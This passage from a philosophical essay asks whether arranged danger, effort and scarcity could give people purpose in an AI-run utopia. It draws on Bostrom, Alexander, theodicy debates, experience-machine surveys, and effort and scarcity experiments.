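Climbing Everest, a popular example of a purpose that people invent for themselves, is poor evidence that a safe climb would satisfy them, because the mountain still kills people nearly every year. Chess is better evidence, because millions of people take it seriously even though computers have beaten the best human players for decades, most players earn nothing, and a lost game hurts only their pride. So a goal can absorb people even if nothing outside the game depends on it. This is evidence about motivation, and it leaves open whether a life made up entirely of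 such goals would lack something.

In *Book Review*, an essay on *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander doubts that sports would stay absorbing. If a computer could work out from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would lift next year, a weightlifting contest would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. In his example, one lifter loses because they took a day off for their mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies, whoever could afford the best body would win.

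Games therefore need limits on what people know as well as on what they may do. Bostrom makes a related suggestion in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*. If people lived for hundreds of years, he says, ignorance might become scarce, and they might save some mysteries for later as they would a rare bottle of champagne. People can do this for themselves, provided that the system doesn't volunteer the answers. A football fan, for example, avoids hearing the score before watching a recording.

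### The gift of purpose

Bostrom answers the complaint about fake purposes by making one person's welfare depend on another's effort. Suppose Ben cares about Ana, and Ana comes to want him to climb a certain mountain without help. Sending a machine wouldn't give her what she wants, so Ben now has a real reason to climb. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* calls this the "gift of purpose". Bostrom admits to Clearer Thinking that the two-person version is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. For example, people who send robots to perform a ritual may not have kept up the tradition. His interviewer adds that a wedding speech may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is.

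In Alexander's version, Ana pledges to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest, and if she can't keep the pledge by willpower, she uses technology to make herself sad. Ana benefits too, because she makes a positive difference by giving Ben something to do. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky" and suggests a more natural version, in which people compete in something like the World Cup in front of a community that cares about the result.

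It isn't obvious what makes the pledge a gimmick, because Ana really will be unhappy if Ben fails. The expected harm is fairly small, though. If she would lose 20 points from being sad and Ben succeeds nine times out of ten, she loses 2 points on average. She also agreed to the pledge, unlike a patient who waits for medicine while designers keep a drone on the ground.

If Ben fails, Ana's sadness no longer does anybody any good, so she has every reason to get rid of it, and Ben, who cares about her, has every reason to encourage her. If both know in advance that she will, little depends on his climb. If she has arranged things so that she can't, she will suffer for a purpose that has already failed. Ben may not even want the gift, since a friend who announces that she will be miserable unless he climbs Everest is putting pressure on him, whatever her motives.

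One way to tell the good cases from the gimmicks is to ask whether someone would still have the wish if the other person had plenty to do. A couple want their friend to write his own speech even if he is very busy. Football fans don't want their team to win in order to keep the players occupied. Ana's pledge fails the test because she adopted it only because Ben was short of purposes. A system can respect wishes that pass this test by leaving them alone. But a system that created wishes to supply purpose, and scored each purpose by how much depended on it, would have a reason to make Ana's sadness as deep as possible.

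Alexander also looks for purposes that don't depend on someone's decision to supply them, and thinks the best the book can offer is religious or nearly religious ritual. For example, robots can't fast on Yom Kippur for anyone, and perhaps a hardworking grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her. The grandmother's wish has two advantages over Ana's pledge. She formed it for her own reasons, and she is no longer alive to release anyone from it. But nobody living suffers if her descendants forget her, so the wish can't give them a purpose as weighty as rescuing someone. Alexander concedes that people in such a world may be unable to make a unique contribution to the lives of many living people, and adds that most people don't make one now.

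### Places without rescue

Alexander says the only sentences in *Deep Utopia* that he liked without reservation are a few brief references to zones where utopia is suspended. In these zones, there are no nanobots to rescue people as there are everywhere else, and anyone who dies stays dead. Climbers who want real danger can go there, and everyone else can stay safe.

Alexander then asks what should happen when a climber who chose the zone is dying in a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. He suggests that people might agree on a safe word beforehand, and leaves open whether the law should allow zones without one.

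A safe word may solve more of the problem than it first seems to. Suppose that of every 100 falls that would be fatal without help, 60 kill the climber at once and 40 leave her injured but able to speak. A rescue service that came only when it heard the word could save those 40, who might otherwise have lain there begging. The other 60 would still die, so climbers would still have plenty to fear. Anyone who wanted to abolish the safe word would have to explain what the 40 preventable deaths added. Perhaps some climbers want above all to be beyond reach, and a safe word would spoil the climb for them, but most of what courage needs is present without those deaths.

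Keeping the zone means accepting the 60 remaining deaths. Because the nanobots are absent, nobody watches a particular climber fall and decides to do nothing, but whoever keeps the zone open knows roughly how many people will die there each year. Governments that leave mountains open to climbers know this too, but unlike the zone's designers, they can't make the mountains safe.

The harm is greater if people live in such a zone instead of visiting it. Alexander imagines utopia's version of the Amish, who do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn fails. An adult might choose that life for the sake of useful work, but if the corn failed, a child born on the farm would also go hungry without having chosen to live there.

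### Hick's paradise and the illusion reply

Theologians have asked for centuries why someone who could catch every falling climber might let some fall, since the God of traditional theism could prevent any harm and yet people suffer. In *Philosophy of Religion*, Hick (1963) argues that God made the world as a place of "soul-making", where free people develop their characters by dealing with real difficulties.

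To support this, Hick imagines a paradise where nobody can suffer. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a bank robbed of a million dollars finds another million in its safe, and a falling mountain climber floats gently to the ground. Gravity would have to work at some times and not at others, so there could be no science. Nobody would need courage because there would be no danger, and he thinks people couldn't form the idea of generosity. Such a world might be very pleasant, but it would be the worst possible place to develop character.

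But the inhabitants of Hick's paradise would soon notice that falling climbers float, so his argument covers only harmless situations that people know to be harmless. It doesn't rule out harmless situations that they believe to be dangerous. Jason (1980), in *Is the Soul-Making Defense Sound?*, describes a world of "benign deception", in which God sometimes makes people believe that an earthquake has struck or that an acquaintance needs a kidney. They can respond well or badly without anyone getting hurt.

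Jason's main example is a man who stands to inherit a million dollars if he kills his uncle and gets away with it. He creeps into the house and brings down the knife, but God stops the knife and makes him believe it struck. The man then feels remorse or delight, and his character develops or shows itself just as it would have after a real murder. God can later reveal the truth, erase the memory or leave the illusion in place.

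One objection is that this would make God a liar. Jason replies that people sometimes lie to prevent pain, as a father might to a daughter with leukemia, and asks whether a "Cosmic Liar" is worse than a "Cosmic Crippler". Another objection is that people can learn from their choices only if they see the real consequences. Jason replies that it is enough for them to see what they believe are the consequences.

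Richard Swinburne, who has defended a position close to Hick's for many years, concedes much of this. In the lecture *The Problem of Evil*, he accepts that people who only seemed to be helping others in pain would plausibly have just as much opportunity to show whether they were committed to good or evil. One of his two other objections is that they would have no real responsibility for each other. If I can decide whether to give you a camcorder but can't hurt you or hold back your education, very little about your life depends on me. Swinburne compares this to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one but adds that he will be watching and will step in at the first mistake.

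The other objection is that the deception would be wrong. In *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, Swinburne changes the story so that the father pretends he won't step in but always does. Swinburne proposes a "Principle of Honesty", which forbids God to make a world in which people are systematically wrong about important matters and cannot find out. The principle also forbids the reverse, a world in which people's actions cause suffering they could never discover.

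Swinburne's wording of the principle doesn't exclude Jason's temporary illusions, since the people deceived later learn the truth. But once people knew about the illusions, they would have reason to doubt real emergencies. If they learned that nine out of ten distress calls in the mountains were staged, a climber deciding whether to risk her life would know that probably nobody needed rescuing. Some climbers would stay in their tents, and people who really were stranded would be less likely to get help. A system could avoid this by never revealing the truth or by erasing people's memories, but Swinburne's principle forbids that kind of deception.

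Swinburne would also object to a world where designers had kept only the milder limits. He imagines someone who accepts that there should be diseases, but none that kill, and accidents that disable people for only a year or two. He calls such a world a "toy-world", where things matter, but not very much. Keeping the steep rock and preventing the avalanches would move the world in that direction. Vaccines and anesthetics did too, but few people would give those up to make other people's choices matter more.

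In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore holds that courage and compassion require the thought of something bad but don't require that it exist. Audiences can pity King Lear although he never lived. Moore thinks their response is more valuable if they know the suffering is fictional than if they wrongly believe it is real. He also holds that compassion for real pain is never good enough to outweigh the pain it requires. If he is right, a good play is better on the whole than either a staged emergency or a real one.

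Moore allows one exception. If something bad already exists and nobody can avoid it, compassion for it makes the world better. This is close to the critic's distinction between unavoidable limits and chosen ones. The exception explains why someone can admire a rescue after an earthquake and still refuse to cause an earthquake to make one possible. But Moore's argument is about harm that occurs, and danger is only a chance of harm. On most days a dangerous climb hurts nobody, so it may be worth the risk of an injury even if it could never be worth an actual injury.

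Much of the theological case doesn't carry over to an AI system. Swinburne thinks God may let people suffer because he is like a parent to them and has given them everything they have, and because he can compensate them after death if their lives have been bad on balance. Designers have no such standing, and they can't compensate a climber who has died. But they can ask people what dangers they want, which God couldn't do before he made anyone. Hick's argument is more useful to designers if they restrict it to volunteers.

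### A century as Napoleon

People could also volunteer for an illusion. Alexander imagines someone in utopia who wants struggle and passion. He enters a simulation with little or no memory of having lived before, and lives a human lifetime as Napoleon, starting with his birth on Corsica in 1769. He can also order a version with less downtime, or one in which he invades Cancún instead of Russia.

This Napoleon believes that he can die and that France depends on him, so his experience has everything that the climber's above a net lacks. The deception is much less objectionable than Jason's earthquakes would be, because he agreed to it and will wake from it. Alexander suggests that people might also learn something about their characters. Someone who woke from a simulation of nineteenth-century America and learned that they had owned slaves without ever questioning it would be ashamed, even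 if no slaves had existed.

It matters, however, whether there really were no slaves. If the soldiers in Napoleon's armies are conscious, the deaths at Austerlitz are real, and the soldiers didn't volunteer. If they aren't conscious, Napoleon defeats no one in battle and his laws free no one. He can still show skill, as a chess player can against a computer, but he isn't responsible for anyone.

He would also find it harder to withdraw his earlier consent. The climber in the crevasse can shout that she has changed her mind. Napoleon on Saint Helena, ill and in exile, may wish his life were over, but he doesn't know there is anyone he could ask to let him out. Designers could have the system wake him if his suffering passed a level he chose beforehand. He would then have a safety net that he had agreed to but no longer knew about.

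### What people say about the experience machine

In 1974, Nozick introduced the experience machine and asked readers whether they would float in its tank for the rest of their lives, believing that everything they experienced was real. He expected them to refuse, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. If so, the secretly guarded climber may have lost something even if she never finds out.

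Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse because they prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. His paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reverses the choice. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a man comes to your door, explains that because of a mix-up your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

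De Brigard gave three versions of the story to 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each. Of those told that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 percent stayed, and of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 percent stayed. In a later version, participants were told only that real life was not at all like the life they had known, and 59 percent stayed.

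Most participants should have left for Monaco if they cared above all about reality or only about pleasure, since life there would have been real and they would have had money. Attachment to the life they knew explains why so many stayed. But the groups were small, and with 24 people, a result of 50 percent is compatible with anything from about 30 to 70 percent among students in general.

Attachment to one's present life needn't be a bias, either, since someone who unplugs may lose everyone they love. *Experience machine experiments*, which reports a newer survey on relationships and individual differences, credits Basil Smith with suggesting that this loss could explain De Brigard's results and be a perfectly rational reason to stay. On that reading, the students may have cared more about particular people than about reality or habit.

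In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that status quo bias also best explains why people refuse Nozick's original offer. In a study published in 2014, he tried to remove the bias. When he gave students Nozick's scenario, 84 percent preferred reality. He asked others to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. He told them to assume that the machine worked perfectly and to ignore the effects on the stranger's family and on society. Of this group, 55 percent chose the machine.

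The share choosing the machine therefore rose from 16 to 55 percent, but the 39-point rise can't all be attributed to status quo bias. The second scenario also removed family duties and the fear that the machine would break down, and people may choose differently for a stranger than for themselves. Even then, 45 percent chose reality for a man who had been much happier in the machine.

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, under a third of participants said they would enter Nozick's experience machine, but about half would take a pill with similar effects. Nearly nine in ten would take a pill that improved their overall functioning and left them in touch with the world. Some of the resistance to the machine may therefore come from dislike of its tank and wires.

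The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses the objection that trained philosophers are better judges of such cases than students. Even if they are, they have also spent their lives outside the machine, and training may not remove a preference for what they know. De Brigard has since taken a stronger position in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which points to risk aversion as well as status quo bias, and to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. Their experience is evidence that artificial purpose can satisfy people. But users of Second Life know that it is virtual, so their experience tells us little about whether people would accept being deceived.

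If a bias explains why people refuse the machine, their refusal is weak evidence that reality has value, but the bias isn't evidence that reality has no value. The surveys are also about whole lives, whereas a secretly guarded climber is on a real mountain with real friends and is wrong only about the danger. The survey results therefore don't measure how much that mistake matters.

Status quo bias suggests a useful check on opinions about danger. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that people who oppose a change in one direction should also consider a change in the other. People who have always lived with deadly cliffs may feel that a guard would ruin climbing. They should ask whether people who had always lived with a guard would be right to remove it, knowing that some of their friends would die. Someone who would change nothing in either case probably values familiarity more than danger.

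### Courage, generosity and being needed

Courage depends less on real danger than the critics of optimizers suppose. A soldier who throws herself on a grenade to save her friends is no less brave if the grenade turns out to be a dud, because she had good reason to think it would explode. By the same standard, the secretly guarded climber is as brave as the unguarded one, which fits Swinburne's concession about illusory choices.

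The main reason to keep danger real is honesty. People who know the truth can be brave about a danger only if it exists, so a system that must never mislead anyone must either allow some real danger or give up this kind of courage. If designers reward courage and survival but not honesty, the system will secretly guard every climb, because that scores well on both. Designers who want to preserve courage therefore have to include honesty in the objective too.

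A climber who learns that she was secretly guarded may feel cheated, perhaps strongly enough to stop climbing. That is a good practical reason not to guard her secretly, but it doesn't show that she was any less brave on the wall. She might also feel differently in a year, when she is glad to be alive.

Generosity is harder to preserve by illusion because it involves another person. The climber who rescues a robot she believes is her friend shows that she is willing to risk her life for a friend, but she hasn't helped anyone. For her to help someone, designers would need a person who was really in trouble.

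Swinburne argues that the person in trouble gains too, because it is good to be of use to others, even through one's own suffering. In the lecture, he points out that victims of a rail crash and their relatives take some comfort if the crash leads to better signals. But this is comfort about a crash that has already happened. Nobody would think it a favor to be put on a train that the railway had chosen to crash. Nor does such comfort answer the stranded partner's complaint.

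People can be generous in small ways, such as writing a letter to a friend, without anyone being harmed, so Hick went too far in thinking that people in his paradise couldn't form the idea of generosity.

Being needed is the good that illusion can't preserve at all. The secretly guarded climber may still be brave, but a woman who wrongly believes that her friend needs her isn't needed. Swinburne likewise distinguishes being of use from knowing about it. He says that when people are glad to learn they have helped, they are glad about the help and not about learning of it, so the help must have been good before they knew. This suggests that someone could have the good without ever feeling it. A climber who carried a parcel over a pass as an exercise, and never learned that it held the only medicine in the valley, would have been needed, though she would have missed most of what people enjoy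 about being needed.

Hammerton explains that on Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life, a fully meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people in Bostrom's utopia could no longer do that. Bostrom answers that they could still be virtuous and love the good things around them. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh such goods against what people would lose. Loving good things is also different from being needed, since those things would exist whether or not anyone loved them.

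Parenting is the hardest case. Arena Magazine reports Bostrom's worry that if an AI nanny could raise a child better, parents who did the job themselves would always be doing some harm. But in the interview with Bi, Bostrom says he thinks something valuable would be lost even if a robot could replace a parent without anyone noticing, because the relationship between that parent and the child would not have continued.

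Like the man who wanted his sister and not a likeness, a daughter who wants her father can't get what she wants from a machine. In Bostrom's utopia even this need is optional, because human nature is malleable and a system could edit her until the nanny satisfied her completely. Her need for him would then be a chosen limit. The system would keep that limit by leaving her as she was, without anyone holding back help to give her father something to do, and she would still get what she wanted whenever he came home.

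## Experiments on arranged effort and arranged scarcity

For decades, psychologists have studied effort and scarcity by making tasks harder and goods scarcer than they need to be. The experimenters choose these limits and could lift them at any moment, so the results help to show whether a chosen limit can still make an activity feel meaningful or a thing feel worth having. They don't measure process value, because on Hurka's and Bradford's theories a hard climb is worth something even if the climber doesn't feel that it is.

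### Pointless sums

People and other animals tend to choose the easier of two ways to get the same reward, which psychologists call the law of least effort. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) accept this but review extensive evidence that effort can also add value. Marathon runners, for example, put in great effort even though they end up more or less where they started.

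In the Hidden Brain podcast episode *Doing it the Hard Way*, Michael Inzlicht describes a task designed to have no point. The episode lists Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht's 2025 paper *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* among its sources. One group sees a four-digit number, such as 2514, and adds 3 to each digit, which gives 5847. Another group adds 0 to each digit, so they only have to remember the number and repeat it. Those who added 3 rated the task more important and meaningful, though not necessarily fun. In some cases they also felt they were learning or mastering something.

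The comparison suits the specification reply because both groups produce a useless four-digit number and only the effort differs. But the participants may not have thought the sums were useless. A scientist had asked for them, and people may assume that a harder task contributes more to the research. Verhallen and Robben (1994), in *Scarcity and preference*, report that women who believed they were testing recipe books often said, when told the truth, that they liked taking part in a scientific experiment even more. Researchers could check for this by telling people that a computer will delete their answers unread.

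In another of Inzlicht's studies, some people wrote a short essay and others had ChatGPT write one. The human essays got marks in the high 60s and ChatGPT's got marks in the 80s, but people who wrote their own found the experience more meaningful and important. Effort was not the only difference between the groups, however, since only those who wrote their own essays had expressed their own thoughts. Effort is also not the only difference in the "IKEA effect", in which people value a box they assembled themselves more than one an expert built.

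Inzlicht grants that some of the added meaning may come from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. Someone who has just spent ten minutes on tedious sums can ease that discomfort by deciding that the sums mattered. Inzlicht doesn't think dissonance explains all of the added meaning, and he agrees with his interviewer that people still feel a meaning they have talked themselves into. But if dissonance did explain all of it, people would find meaning in whatever a system put them through, including the heavier laundry, and a designer couldn't use their ratings to tell which difficulties were worth keeping.

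Evidence from people's choices is less favorable to effort. Stähler cites a 2024 meta-analysis by David and colleagues that supports the view that effort is unpleasant. In a conference talk, *Searching for lab-based evidence that mental effort can be inherently rewarding*, Donkin says that such evidence has been surprisingly hard to find, and that people in online studies concentrate on doing as little mental work as possible. When they do make an unnecessary effort, they may have many reasons other than finding it rewarding in itself. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* describes a number-sorting task in which a quarter of participants kept choosing effort even when it brought no extra money. Some said afterward that the task interested them, that they didn't want to sit waiting for the next round, or that they wanted to stay in practice.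 They may also have wanted to impress the experimenter.

Inzlicht's team repeatedly offered people a choice between a little effort and ten seconds of doing nothing, and they preferred the effort. This suggests that not everyone would be idle in a world without necessary work. But it's weak evidence that people want difficulty itself, because an easy amusement might also have relieved the boredom.

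These findings are consistent with each other if people find effort unpleasant at the time but judge it meaningful. They also help explain how an objective could destroy something people value. Because people tend to choose less effort, a system that learned their preferences from their choices would remove it, while one that learned from their later ratings of how meaningful the task was would keep some. Designers who want to write difficulty into an objective therefore can't rely on choices alone to measure how much people value it.

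### Hard leisure

Most people wouldn't do sums like these for pleasure, but many do Sudoku. A Sudoku puzzle fits Suits's definition of a game fairly well, since the solver could instead copy the answer from the back of the book. In *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) asked whether hard leisure could supply some of the purpose that people now get from work. They ran five studies with a total of 2,569 participants.

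| Study | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,145 | Ratings of activities | Effortful activities seemed more meaningful but less enjoyable |
| 2a and 2b | 375 and 389 | Experiments comparing Sudoku with watching videos | Sudoku felt more meaningful |
| 3 | 400 | Experiment comparing Sudoku with an easy game, Click-to-Reveal | Sudoku felt more meaningful |
| 4 | 260 | Reports on activities during daily life | Effortful leisure felt meaningful and stayed enjoyable, while other activities tended to become less enjoyable as effort rose |

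Only the three experiments in the middle of the table are good evidence that the activity caused the feeling. The third of these is the most useful because it compared two games, whereas watching a video differs from solving a puzzle in many ways. Even so, the pleasure of reaching an orderly solution may contribute to Sudoku's meaning along with the effort.

The daily reports came from experience sampling, in which people record what they are doing and how it feels as they do it. This avoids relying on memories that dissonance may have improved. It also lets researchers compare leisure with the rest of life, and extra effort reduced enjoyment only outside leisure. This fits Gingerich's view that games are valuable partly because nobody has to play them.

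But people can give up a hobby more easily than a job. Those who hate crosswords stop doing them, so the hard leisure that people report is mostly the kind they like, while the other hard activities they report include ones they hate but can't avoid, such as filling in tax forms. The difference between leisure and other activities could therefore appear even if freedom added nothing to anyone's enjoyment of a particular task. To rule this out, researchers would have to give people the same hard task, letting some choose it and assigning it to the rest.

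Campbell and colleagues suggest that effortful leisure could supplement or replace the purpose people once found at work. Their experiments support supplementing it better than replacing it, because they compared hard leisure with easy leisure. They found that an evening of Sudoku feels more meaningful than an evening of videos, but a nurse who lost her job to a machine would want to know how Sudoku compares with nursing. Even if both took the same effort, puzzles wouldn't replace the product value of her old job.

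### How much effort, and for whom

Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht report in *Why a work challenge is a good thing* that, in a preliminary study, people found more meaning in harder tasks, but only up to a certain point. Beyond that point meaning could either level off or fall, and in the leisure experiments it leveled off.

If too much effort lowers meaning, an optimizer that scored only meaning would stop adding difficulty once meaning peaked. If meaning levels off instead, the same optimizer might assign either a puzzle at the start of the plateau or one twice as hard. Designers could fix this by also scoring enjoyment, because the ratings in the first leisure study suggest that the harder puzzle would usually be less fun. They would still need to measure where the plateau begins, and a level that suits a patient solver might be far too hard for someone else.

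People also differ in how much meaning they get from effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort* reports five studies with 3,323 people, including students, other adults and military veterans. It finds that this tendency is a stable trait and treats it as part of conscientiousness. A system that set everyone's difficulty by the average would overload people low in the trait and bore those high in it. If people chose their own level, as climbers choose routes, designers wouldn't have to find the right one for each person. But people who dislike effort in the moment might choose less than they would later be glad of.

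Other people's example could help with that. Zohar and Inzlicht ran 12 studies in which 1,957 people chose repeatedly between a hard task and an easy one (abstract reprinted in Lewis, 2026, *Inside the Mind*). Those who heard that earlier participants had consistently picked the hard task did more of it than people who heard nothing. Those who heard that others usually took the easy task also did more work than people who heard nothing. Hearing about other people's work on an unrelated task made no difference. The abstract reports no ratings of meaning, so the findings don't show that the extra work felt worthwhile, but they do give some support to self-imposed rules. A climbing club whose members refuse the lift might keep newcomers climbing by example, even if a few members took the lift.

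### Whether the feeling would last

The participants in all these studies came from a world in which effort usually brings rewards. *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) proposes three ways to resolve the paradox, and each leads to a different guess about a world where effort no longer brings rewards.

People may mistakenly think they value effort because they credit it with the good feelings that come from its outcomes. In that case, a system could supply the outcomes directly and people would lose very little. Or people may seek effort only when it brings the greatest reward. They would then stop once a machine could get them the same reward without effort, although a game could keep them going by offering rewards, such as winning, that a machine can't provide. The third possibility is that valuing effort protects people from doing too little, while disliking it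 protects them from doing too much. This disposition might persist after it stopped being useful, much as people still crave sugar when they have plenty to eat.

Learning complicates all three. Inzlicht tells Hidden Brain that people in his laboratory worked harder at a new task if they had previously learned that effort brings rewards. He thinks this happens because trying hard feels much the same whatever the task, so people learn to expect a reward when they have that feeling. If he is right, people who add 3 to each digit may be drawing on what they learned from years of school, work and sport. Arranged effort could then feel meaningful to the first generation that didn't need to work, but much less so to their grandchildren. Studies of retired people wouldn't settle the question, because most retirees needed to make an effort for forty years before retiring.

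### The cookie jar

Scarcity experiments can more easily separate the cause of a limit from its size, because a researcher can give people the same shortage but different explanations for it. In the best-known example, Worchel, Lee and Adewole's *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975), women at the University of North Carolina tasted and rated a chocolate chip cookie. Some took it from a jar of ten and others from a jar of two.

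For some of the women, the number of cookies stayed the same. For others, a second experimenter came in and swapped their jar for another, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. He said either that he had taken the wrong jar by accident or that the people in his own sessions had eaten more or fewer cookies than he expected. The women then rated how much they would like to eat more on a nine-point scale. The table reverses the original scale, so that 9 means "very much", and averages the ratings of women who heard that many participants would follow them with those of women who heard that only a few would.

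| Cookies in the jar at the end | Number never changed | Changed by accident | Changed because of other people's appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Ten | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Women with two cookies wanted more of them than women with ten did, and wanted them most if they had watched the supply shrink. Women who went from two cookies to ten were less interested than those who had ten all along. Worchel and colleagues explain the effect of the shrinking supply partly by reactance, the tendency to want something more when one's freedom to have it is threatened. The cause of the change also mattered, at least when cookies became scarce. Women were keenest when they thought other people had eaten the rest, which the researchers suggest they took as a sign that the cookies were good.

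The accidental shortage did not raise desire the most, though one might expect it to if people valued unavoidable limits more than chosen ones. But neither explanation revealed that somebody had removed the cookies to see how the women would react. The experiment shows that an arranged shortage can increase desire if people believe that nobody arranged it.

It's also doubtful that the increase did anyone any good. The women with two cookies wanted more, but the shortage had no effect on how they rated the taste. Craving a cookie also isn't one of the goods that the constraint-dependence argument is meant to protect. A system that maximized how much people wanted things could do very well by keeping everyone slightly deprived.

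### Recipe books and people who come later

Verhallen and Robben's experiment came closer to fair sharing. They asked 120 women from the Tilburg area of the Netherlands to choose among recipe books, and promised to send each of them a book she had picked. One book in each set of three was in short supply. Some women heard that the publisher had accidentally sent too few copies, some that earlier participants had liked the book so much that few copies were left, and some that it came from a very small edition. Others heard that it was both popular and from a small edition.

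The women ranked the three books from 1, their first choice, to 3. Books that were scarce because of popularity, a small edition or both had an average rank of 1.74, compared with 2.09 for plentiful books. Books scarce by accident averaged 2.07, so accidental scarcity barely improved a book's rank. In the cookie experiment an accidental loss increased desire, perhaps because the women there watched the jar leave the room, while the women in Tilburg only read about the shortage on a form.

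A small edition is a chosen limit, because the publisher could have printed more, and the women still preferred such books. They also judged books that were scarce for any of the market reasons to be more unusual and more expensive. They seem to have treated the shortage as information about the book. A reader learns nothing about the recipes from an accident, which would explain why accidental scarcity had no appeal. The result doesn't suggest that people prefer limits nobody chose.

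Half the women learned that their group was the first and others would choose after them, while the other half learned that their group was the last. In the first groups, the overall preference for scarce books disappeared, and the preference for the book that was both popular and from a small edition reversed. When the researchers explained the experiment afterward, some women, mostly in the first groups that had seen that book, asked to change their choice. They had probably left the book for the people coming later.

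An arranged shortage can therefore lead people to hold back for others, which the ten-bed hut is partly meant to do. Verhallen and Robben think social pressure explains the restraint better than altruism does, because women with little interest in recipe books held back no more than the enthusiasts. Whatever the motive, the restraint helped nobody, like the rescue of the robot, because the shortage was made up. The groups were small, with 11 to 17 women hearing each explanation under each condition.

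### What later studies found

Marketing researchers have since run many scarcity experiments. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 results from 131 studies and found that scarcity raised people's intention to buy a product by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between different rating scales. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who sees the scarce product is keener to buy than a random person who sees a plentiful one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if scarcity had no effect.

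The effect was much larger on what people inferred about the product. Scarcity raised judgments of popularity by 0.71 and of quality by 0.47, but attitudes toward the product by only 0.15. This fits the Tilburg results, where people appeared to treat a shortage mainly as evidence about the scarce item. Enjoyment rose by 0.33, which suggests that the finding that scarcity did not change how the cookies tasted may not be typical, although that figure is based on only 14 results.

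Barton and colleagues left out accidental shortages, so their averages can't show whether those have less effect than arranged ones. They calculate that it would take 20,400 unpublished results of zero to cancel the effect on buying, but this assumes the missing results average zero, and some may be negative. In a 1991 meta-analysis, Michael Lynn found a small average effect on perceived value, a correlation of 0.12, with large differences between studies.

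In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) report repeating 20 studies of scarcity, with some strong successes and some undeniable failures. Most of the studies concerned how thinking about scarcity or lacking resources affects people, rather than the appeal of scarce products. One of the failures, closer to the cookie jar experiment, was *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences*, which had argued that scarcity sharpens people's preferences among products of the same kind. In the repeat, people chose an average of 2.92 different vegetables when vegetables were scarce and 2.86 when they were abundant, a difference that chance easily explains.

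### Shortages that people see through

People in the ten-bed hut would know that someone had limited it to ten beds, and why. Most scarcity experiments depend on participants not knowing that the scarcity was arranged, or why. Verhallen and Robben, for example, recruited homemakers because students in a pilot study had become suspicious.

Worchel and colleagues ran a second experiment to test the effect of suspicion. They repeated four of their original conditions and then questioned the women closely about what they thought was going on. Of the 66 women whose ratings they used, 13, or about a fifth, had worked out the hypothesis. The other 53 showed the familiar pattern, though some of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Among the 13, the pattern was reversed, with the lowest ratings for cookies that had become scarce. Thirteen people in four groups are too few to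 establish a reversal, but including them removed the effect of scarcity from the overall results. A system that arranges shortages for a whole society can't exclude the people who notice, as researchers can.

Like Elster's jurors, these women had found out the purpose of the exercise, which was to change how they felt by adjusting a jar of cookies. Worchel and colleagues think the women were being uncooperative, which is a natural response to finding that out.

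Studies of advertising found similar results. Mukherjee and Lee, in *Scarcity Appeals in Advertising*, found in three studies that announcements like "hurry, limited quantities" improved people's opinion of a product only if they already expected it to be scarce. In an experiment with 130 students, reported in *Mood affects consumer inferences of marketers’ scarcity claim as a sales tactic*, those in a bad mood relied on the rule of thumb that scarce things are valuable and rated the product higher, while those in a good mood were warier. So a person's response to the same staged shortage may change with their mood.

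However, a buyer who distrusts "limited quantities" usually suspects that the claim is false and that the warehouse is full. An AI system could keep a real shortage and say openly that it was doing so on purpose. Ferrari does something like this. Barton and colleagues quote an account of its founding principle, which was to build one car fewer than people want to buy. Customers can know about the policy and still want the car, because its exclusivity depends on how many exist and not on why there are so few. A shortage can therefore keep working when people know it is deliberate, if they want what the shortage itself produces. That helps with status, which needs others to go without, but it's less clear that it helps with generosity, because a guest who gives up a bed in the hut knows that the designers could have supplied another.

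### The same task with a different reason

None of these experiments compares an obstacle people know is unavoidable with the same obstacle when they know someone left it there for their benefit. The effort studies compare hard tasks with easy ones. The scarcity studies vary the explanation for the shortage, but none of the explanations is that it is meant to benefit people.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask three groups to sort the same hundred medical records by hand. They would tell the first group that the clinic's computer had failed and that patients were waiting. They would tell the second that the computer worked but the clinic had switched it off to give volunteers something useful to do. They would tell the third that the computer had already sorted the records and the task was just an exercise. The work would be equally difficult for all three groups, but only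 the first two would produce something the clinic needed. If the second group found the work less meaningful than the first, the difference would measure how much meaning people feel is lost when they know somebody chose the limit. A difference between the second and third groups would mostly reflect how much people value being useful.

The researchers would have to make the second story true, or they would only be testing another deception. The clinic would have to actually switch off its computer, and the patients would have to wait.

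## Experiments on reversible choices and self-set limits

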